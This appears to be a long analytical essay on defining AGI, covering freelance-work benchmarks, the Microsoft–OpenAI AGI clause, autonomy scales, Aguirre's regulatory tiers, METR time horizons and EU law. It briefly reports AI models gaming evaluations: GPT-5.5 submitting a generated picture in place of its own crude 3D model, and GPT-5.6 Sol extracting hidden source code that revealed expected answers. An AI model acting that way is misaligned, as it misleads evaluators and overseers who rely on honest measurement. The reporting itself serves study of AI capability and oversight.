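| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

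The November figure comes from comparisons that Anthropic published. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports it alongside about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1% for Fable 5, because testers had evaluated only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

Many of the early failures were crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the products and missing parts in 35.7%, including an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes. Even in these early results, performance looked different when measured by projects completed than by money earned. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of their total value. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 compared with $1,180.

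Some of the later improvement came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them. Better models mattered too, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 under these conditions, although it had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50. If an agent spends $150 on a project that a person would do for $200, the client saves little and might reasonably keep hiring the person.

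The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a picture of its own crude 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the model to notice. A contract that relied on the AI judge could have taken effect far too early.

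### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts on 71% of GDPval tasks, but it scored 2.5% on the freelance projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The model used a lower reasoning setting for RLI, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Errors might accumulate over a long project. If a project has ten parts and a model gets each one right 74% of the time, independently of the others, it completes

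0.74^10 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5% of projects. That is close to the 4% that the best model scored in February 2026. But the Center for AI Safety later found that models did not fail more often on projects that took people longer. If accumulated errors were the main cause, they should have.

The kind of work explains more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and models usually deliver text or office files. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of design, video, 3D and audio work, partly because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the result. Models of the time were much weaker at this than at text. The early successes included reports, logos, sound effects and code for interactive charts. By July 2026, models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Brand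 and Burnham note that the agents also had to use less capable programs because their Linux computers could not run Photoshop.

In February 2026, then, people could have cited GDPval to argue that AGI had arrived or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it hadn't. The gap between the two has probably narrowed since, but 41.3% of projects is still less than half.

Neither test shows whether a model could hold a job. Brand and Burnham point out that both give the model a single set of instructions and grade a single delivery, without the questions and revisions of normal work. If models score highly, they expect people to keep their jobs but spend more time delegating and checking. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tried something closer to employment by giving models the organisation's own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1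 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the marks, but a manager may still have to redo work with that score. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models, nor any of the four others tested, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI more narrowly as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. The definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

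### How wording moved a forecast by 69 years

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

The gap is hard to justify. The question about full automation was about occupations rather than tasks, but an occupation consists of tasks. Both questions were also about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption should not have affected the answers. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of real jobs, including the awkward duties that a list of tasks omits, or perhaps they allowed for slow adoption anyway.

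The dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents gave them before anyone had published results on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. The effect of the wording still matters for OpenAI's promise to help a rival that has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. If experts' even-odds date can shift by 69 years when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks, OpenAI and the rival could easily disagree about whether the rival had met that condition.

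### Gato and a text-only office worker

Gato fails the Charter's test by any method of counting, and its unusual range of modalities gains it no credit. In the invented economy, it would not outperform people at any of the 50 tasks. Its captions, conversation and block stacking came closest to paid work, but none was good enough for a customer to keep paying for it. It could hardly attempt GDPval, since its context window holds only a page or two of text and it cannot produce a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

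A text-only model that does much office work has the opposite profile. It handles one modality, but in the invented economy it qualifies as an AGI by occupations and by wages. It can write code that produces spreadsheets, charts and web pages, but it cannot look at the results. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5, which can process images, to check its work carefully, the share of runs in which it inspected its files visually rose from 15% to 97%. With some other improvements to the set-up, the rate of serious formatting errors in its slides fell from 86% to 64%. A text-only model would also fail most of the design and video work in the Remote Labor Index.

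The economic test therefore ranks the office model far above Gato, which is what a labour ministry would want. A safety regulator should be more careful with the test, because it doesn't measure danger. Skill at bookkeeping raises a system's score without making it dangerous, while a program that only designs nerve agents would score close to zero because there is almost no legitimate demand for it.

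## What happened when contracts depended on AGI

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies had billions of dollars at stake and stood to gain from opposite answers, so their contract is a good test of whether AGI can work as a trigger. They changed the terms several times and then stopped using the word "AGI".

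| Terms | Who decided | Evidence | What a yes would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | the board's judgement of the system's performance at work | Microsoft's right to use the AGI system |
| 2023 (as reported) | OpenAI | ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | the same right |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | not published | Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods |
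| April 2026 | nobody | none | nothing |

### A licence for technology short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

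The contract, which became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit, used a different test. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording is almost the same as the Charter's, but it refers to a single system, so a collection of narrow programs could not qualify together. A machine with the knowledge of a dozen Nobel laureates could pass Brockman's test but fail the contract's if it couldn't do ordinary jobs unsupervised.

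The licence excluded AGI because OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the company, intended to govern AGI for everyone's benefit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2020 that a successful AGI might capture an enormous share of all future wealth, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes the remark and points out that the nonprofit could have subsidised access to AGI, or even handed control of it to a government body.

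So the clause began as something close to a safety measure, but its effect depended on who applied it. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website at the time: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." If the board decided that OpenAI had attained it, OpenAI could withhold its best system from Microsoft; otherwise Microsoft lost nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and it had reason to, because the definition gave the board so much discretion. In the invented economy of five occupations, the same text-only system was an AGI by wages but not by hours, so a board that wanted to end the licence could have chosen to count wages.

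### A price for AGI

A later agreement reportedly tied AGI to a profit figure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on investor documents about a 2023 agreement. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

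In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was much of a constraint. She told colleagues it was "larger than 90% of public companies", according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents.

The profit test makes sense as protection for investors, since Microsoft would lose access to new technology only once OpenAI could pay it in full. GeekWire reports from the 2026 trial that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. A footnote to the projection increased that figure by 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI test followed this rising maximum, the standard would have roughly doubled in four years (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07), and a system that qualified in 2025 might have failed in 2029.

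Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the companies could still have disagreed about it. A system may have the "ability to generate" profits before it has earned any, so OpenAI could have offered a forecast as evidence and Microsoft could have insisted on actual profits, which might have come years later. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. It also cited a source who believed Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration of AGI than it feared.

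Like paid work, profit has little to do with safety, since a dangerous skill may have no legitimate market. Profit also depends on prices, computing costs and competitors, so a price war could move a system further from counting as AGI even though it did the same work. The profit test weakened the original reason for excluding AGI from the licence, because the nonprofit would have gained control only after the technology could make investors very rich.

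### A panel to check the answer

By 2025 each company had leverage over the other. OpenAI could declare AGI, and Microsoft could block OpenAI's plan to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Microsoft had an effective veto because it had supplied 85% of the limited partners' money. GeekWire's documents show that a financing round led by SoftBank depended on the conversion.

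They reached a deal in October. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that less would depend on the answer:

- Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.
- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
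- Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end with the panel's verdict, though OpenAI would spread the payments over a longer period.
- Its exclusive rights, including the right to sell programmers access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, would last until AGI.

OpenAI still gained from a decision that AGI had been achieved. Microsoft would lose each dollar of revenue that OpenAI stopped sharing and recover at most about 27 cents of it through its 27% stake in OpenAI.

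The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but it had nothing to verify if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. This hardly mattered to Microsoft, which was happy for OpenAI to stay silent. It would matter a great deal in a safety rule that gave a developer new duties once it declared AGI, because the developer could avoid those duties by staying silent.

The announcement also left open who would choose the experts, a question that *OpenAI has an AGI problem* raised at the time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, while Marcus still thought in 2026 that it hadn't. The contract's definition would have narrowed such disagreements, but it left "most" undefined, so whoever chose the panel could have come close to deciding the outcome. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process were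 unchanged.

### Why the companies chose dates and a cap

Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft that no longer depended on deciding whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap that The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses its exclusivity, and it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

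OpenAI gave predictability as a reason. To see what the old terms did to it, suppose that OpenAI owes five equal annual payments, which stop once a panel verifies AGI, and that the chance of this between one payment and the next is h. The expected number of payments is

1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)^2 + (1 − h)^3 + (1 − h)^4.

If h is 5%, Microsoft can expect about 4.5 payments, and if h is 30%, about 2.8. Nobody could have known h, because it depended on technical progress, the members of the panel and how they read the definition. Anyone considering buying shares in OpenAI would have faced the same problem. With a fixed end date, Microsoft would receive five payments, or fewer if they reach the cap.

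A contract clause can work despite uncertainty. If Microsoft thought AGI was far off and OpenAI thought it was near, both could have considered the old terms favorable, which may help explain why they lasted so long. But for the clause to work, the company whose forecast was wrong had to accept the decision on whether AGI had arrived. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term," according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point.

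The companies had already changed the terms when Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have taken that view to the panel and tried to end its payments, but under the new terms his remark did not affect the payments.

### Events that outsiders can observe

Many contracts depend on uncertain events without this trouble. When one drug company buys another, it may promise the seller's shareholders more money if a regulator approves a drug by a certain date. The two sides can disagree about how good the drug is, or whether the buyer delayed it to avoid paying, but not about what "approval" means or whether the regulator granted it. The regulator uses its own standards, publishes its decision and has no stake in the merger, whereas no comparable body certifies AGI.

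In 2026, Amazon announced an immediate $15 billion investment in OpenAI, with another $35 billion to follow "when certain conditions are met". Shortly before, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed The Information's report that the $35 billion could depend on a stock-market listing or an AGI milestone. GeekWire found in the official filings that a listing does oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. A "Mandatory Funding Event" also obliges Amazon to buy them, within five business days, but the public version leaves out the term's definition, so outsiders can't tell whether such an event has occurred.

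Whether that event is AGI remains unconfirmed. Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", but that doesn't rule it out, because this deal would pay out on AGI instead of stopping. If the hidden milestone is AGI, OpenAI would again gain from a finding that AGI had been reached, this time by $35 billion within about a week. The listing is much easier to verify than AGI, but unlike the drug approval, its timing is OpenAI's own decision.

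### A trial that left the question open

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have led a court to say what AGI means. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of betraying its charitable mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. In a filing in the case, OpenAI (2025) described AGI simply as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which, read literally, would include a chess program.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the subject out of the trial as far as possible. She told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks, The Information reports. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury's role was only advisory, as Fortune (2026) notes, but the court dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft.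 Musk said he would appeal. Because the ruling was about a deadline, it gives no guidance on whether any model is an AGI.

### What Gato would have triggered

If OpenAI had built Gato, the model would have failed the 2019 definition, just as it fails the Charter's. But only the board's good faith would have protected Microsoft, and a board that wanted a pretext for declaring AGI could have cited Gato's 604 tasks. Gato would have fallen far short of the profit test, and an expert panel would almost certainly have rejected it.

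Under the April 2026 terms, neither Gato nor a system that outperformed everyone at everything would have changed anything. A trigger that never fires gives no false alarms but misses every real case, so it is fine for sharing revenue but useless for a safety obligation.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter also contains a promise that depends on the word AGI, but this one is meant to protect the public. OpenAI promised to drop out of the race and help any rival that was about to reach AGI first, provided the rival shared its values and took safety seriously. It was worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

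Declaring AGI under the Microsoft contract would have saved OpenAI money, but here OpenAI has an incentive to deny that a rival meets the terms of its promise, because it would then have to stop competing. It would also be judging a competitor whose unreleased models it cannot inspect. It could refuse on the grounds that the rival is not close to AGI, does not share its values, is not careful enough, or is behind OpenAI. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first and the promise has lapsed.

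The published evidence would not oblige OpenAI to act under its Charter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, but that lead is not a forecast of AGI within two years, and the Charter doesn't require OpenAI to publish such a forecast.

The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in a weak legal form. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new corporation adopt the Charter as its principles, which a lawyer in the Delaware office called "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomes the concession but notes that the promise was not legally binding because it was not in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's website still carried both the promise and its suggested condition in August 2026.

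The attorneys general also secured a power that does not depend on AGI. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain objects that the public documents do not fully define the committee's powers, and that nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The power still looks more useful than the promise, because the committee can respond to a danger without first deciding whether the model is an AGI.

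Gato might have come closer to triggering the Charter's promise than to triggering any version of the Microsoft clause, because the promise depends on a forecast. In May 2022, anyone who believed de Freitas that only scale remained could have given DeepMind a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years. That forecast would have been wrong, and this condition would produce many false alarms even if OpenAI's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, since projects with a 51% chance would fail to reach AGI in time 49% of the time. Those false alarms may be acceptable if the promise helps avoid a race, but OpenAI would bear the burden of them and also makes the forecast.

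## Defining AGI by how far a system acts alone

OpenAI's Charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how much supervision that allows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without direction or control from people or other AI systems.

Autonomy is separate from breadth and depth. A thermostat acts alone but does only one very easy task, while a chatbot can explain tax law and organic chemistry better than most people and still do nothing until someone types a question.

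Lassiter and Bent quote two company definitions of an AI agent that differ on what must be independent. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A payroll program that runs a fixed script every month fits only OpenAI's wording. A coding model that plans its own work but asks permission before every change fits Anthropic's wording and arguably not OpenAI's.

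### Autonomy as something people grant

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability. Their six levels describe how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Level | Division of work | Example | Ability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1: Tool | The person stays in full control and hands over minor sub-tasks | grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
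| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI settle goals and tasks as equals | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

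Morris and colleagues argue that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that designers and users choose how much autonomy to grant. The owner of a fully self-driving car might still drive it manually to teach a learner, to enjoy the trip, or because a storm has blocked the sensors. The owner of an AGI would have the same choice, so the risk depends on both the system's ability and the autonomy it is granted.

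Morris and colleagues' forecasts of what unlocks each level of autonomy look less secure. They expected full autonomy to need Exceptional AGI, but the organisation METR already tests models by leaving them to finish long software tasks alone. Genewein and colleagues do not rate current models as even Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues could reply that only successful use counts as "unlocking". People can still give a system more autonomy than its ability justifies, which may be more dangerous.

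The definition of level 5 would also cause problems in a law, because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous system acts in line with people's wishes and knows when to consult them. A system that pursued the wrong goal alone and never consulted anyone would not strictly fit the level, even though it is the kind of system a regulator would most want to catch.

### Autonomy, effect and goals

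Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. At A.0 a system depends entirely on the person in charge. At A.1 it automates one task, and at A.2 it automates several while the person stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

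The autonomy scale depends partly on how many tasks a system automates, so it also partly measures breadth. A thermostat could be rated A.1 because it automates one task, or A.5 because it performs all its tasks without oversight.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that more autonomy always means less direction or oversight. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and its goals are robustly aligned with people's. Morris and colleagues instead cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. A lift, for example, moves by itself, but its passengers choose the floor and can press the stop button. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a system that acts alone gets less step-by-step direction by definition, but people can keep the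 power to stop it.

Autonomy is one of four properties in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of an agent, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change (1 for a constrained effect, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and on where it acts (1 for a simulation, 2 if people carry out its suggestions, 3 for the physical world). The efficacy level is the sum of the two numbers minus one, so an agent with comprehensive control of a physical environment is at E.5. An agent that can only observe is at E.0 in any environment. Goal complexity starts at GC.1, where the agent pursues a single goal directly. At GC.4 it balances and orders many subgoals, and at GC.5 it can also generate its own goals.

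On the three properties other than generality, their ratings of four systems are:

| System | Goal complexity | Efficacy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | GC.4 | E.4 | A.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | GC.4 | E.3 | A.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | GC.3 | E.2 | A.2 |
| AlphaGo | GC.2 | E.1 | A.3 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. A developer's rating at release could therefore become outdated as soon as a customer connects the model to a bank account.

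### Aguirre's three-part reading of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. An auction-bidding bot acts alone, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is extremely good at Go, but none has all three properties. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine with high levels of each could replace people and would be very hard to control.

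Aguirre's rules tighten as a system becomes "strong" in more of the three:

- Strong autonomy means that the system can do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify.
- Strong generality means a wide scope that includes tasks nobody trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies.
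- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the system's best tasks or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | strong in one | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | strong in two | registration with a national authority | approved safety case and independent audits |
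| RT-3 | strong in all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus safeguards such as a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | more than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | the same ban |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems strong in all three would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove they were at fault. They could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, or passive, that it uses little compute, or that it can be reliably controlled.

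Aguirre's proposal differs from the levels of Morris and colleagues by including the words "could easily make it do so." Suppose a company adds a button to its AI agent so that a person must approve each action. The button lowers the agent's autonomy on the Morris scale but doesn't change the result of Aguirre's test, because a customer or a thief could remove it. Aguirre's version suits a safety rule better, since such a rule should cover what people might do with the model after release.

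The leading models of late 2026 would probably be in RT-3, because they can do long tasks alone in many fields, often at an expert's level. Developers would then need official approval before training similar models. People who think such models are still manageable would call this a false alarm. Aguirre thought tools comparable to the best systems of early 2025 were probably manageable, but argued against going much further.

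The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which Aguirre concedes. The three properties are hard to separate, because greatly raising one tends to raise the others. It may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Aguirre suggests training models with a deliberately weak ability to plan, or models that only answer questions. If neither approach works, few highly capable general models could count as passive, and the test of autonomy would add little to the other two.

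Counting strong properties also weights all three equally. An expert virology system that was narrow and passive would be in RT-1 with the trading bots, and its developer would need no permission to train it. Aguirre writes in a note that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. That seems right, but the tier would then depend on whether a system has a particular dangerous skill as well as on how many strong properties it has.

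What counts as "strong" is also a matter of judgement. Aguirre lists DeepMind's MuZero as strongly general, although it is best known for playing board games and Atari, whereas Morris and colleagues classify its close relative AlphaZero as narrow.

The compute cap would need regular revision. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 98-fold in five years, so a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would then need about 10^25. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as methods improve.

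### METR's time horizon

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of an agent's goals from the human effort its tasks require. METR measures something close to this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

The test suite contains about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and relies on estimates for some of the other tasks. The AI agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR (2026), in a March note on its statistical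 methods, gives the curve that it fits to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through both points has h = 4 hours and β = 1, because 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 80% and 1 ÷ (1 + 16/4) = 20%. The model's 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour. With a full set of tasks, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

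GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes, though its 80% horizon was just over an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original series, or eightfold growth per year.

The test then became unable to measure the most capable models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

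Cheating caused a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how testers detected and treated its cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

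Even the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is rough. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change should only have helped the model. The fitted curve no longer had to account for occasional failures on easy tasks, so it became steeper. The model would therefore have passed a contractual threshold of 10 hours only because it failed some easy tasks, which would have helped or hurt the developer depending on which side of the threshold it wanted.

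The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. METR explicitly says they are not the time a model can act alone, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. A model that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is still doing one-hour tasks, even though the total amount of work is large.

The people in the comparison also start without background knowledge of the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. For the November update, METR included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and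 that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for misuse, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time, but repeated attempts by GPT-5 would have solved only about two-thirds of these tasks.

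The measure partly reflects autonomy, because the agent has to finish the task without a person correcting its mistakes. A long horizon is evidence that someone could leave a model to work alone on a substantial software project. The measure does not cover whether anyone will let the model work that way, or whether it would begin a project unasked.

### Whether Gato is "highly autonomous"

Over very short periods, Gato acts entirely on its own. It turns camera images into motor commands 20 times a second, and no person approves the movements. But it normally needs a demonstration to specify the task, and its context window is too short for it to keep track of a long plan.

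On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, Gato is probably at A.3 for autonomy, the same level as AlphaGo, because both act without help once people have started them. If someone has to stand beside the robot in case it goes wrong, A.2 fits better. Gato's efficacy is E.1 in an Atari game and E.3 with a real arm, and its goals are no more complex than GC.2. Waymo's car rates higher than Gato on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but lower on generality.

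Aguirre's tiers give a less consistent answer. A strict official would put Gato in RT-0, since stacking blocks for 20 seconds is hardly a complex action and Gato could not learn new tasks from a prompt. A more lenient official could put it in RT-2, since Aguirre names robots as examples of strong autonomy and 604 tasks could count as strong generality. DeepMind would then have had to register Gato before training it and pay for independent audits before releasing it, which would clearly have been a false alarm.

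Gato could not attempt METR's software tasks. It could stack blocks about half the time, and a person needs a few seconds to do this, so the same method applied to block stacking would give Gato a time horizon of a few seconds.

Whether Gato counts as "highly autonomous" therefore depends on what the phrase means. If it means that nobody intervenes between one action and the next, Gato qualifies, and so does the thermostat. If it means that people can leave the system to do a long, difficult job, Gato fails, but a good coding agent passes. If it means that the system must choose its own goals, a coding agent that only follows its user's instructions also fails.

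"Acts alone" could also mean what a system is permitted to do without human approval, but then its status as AGI would change whenever someone turned the approval requirement on or off. A company that stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, as OpenAI did under its old contract with Microsoft, would turn the requirement off, while a company that wanted to avoid a safety duty would leave it on. Testing the model with approvals turned off, on jobs of a stated length, would give both companies the same result.

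## Legal definitions: general-purpose and frontier models

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly avoided making officials decide whether a model is an AGI, the question that troubled OpenAI and Microsoft. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois instead impose duties on developers of "general-purpose" or "frontier" models. The main test is training compute, combined with the range of a model's abilities, its kind of output or its developer's revenue.

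| Legal category | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | above 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | presumed above 10^25 FLOP | or the European Commission designates it |
| US states: frontier model | above 10^26 operations | broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks |
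| US states: large frontier developer | has trained a frontier model | revenue above $500 million in the previous year |

Ten chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach the lowest of these thresholds in about 116 days at full speed. Reaching the highest in the same time would take ten thousand such chips.

### The EU's first step

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other companies' products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

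This definition tests breadth, but it sets no threshold for "competently" and doesn't list the tasks that make up "a wide range". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a precise list of tasks and capabilities isn't feasible because the models and their uses vary so much. The Commission instead gives an "indicative criterion", under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (speech or text, including code), images from text, or video from text.

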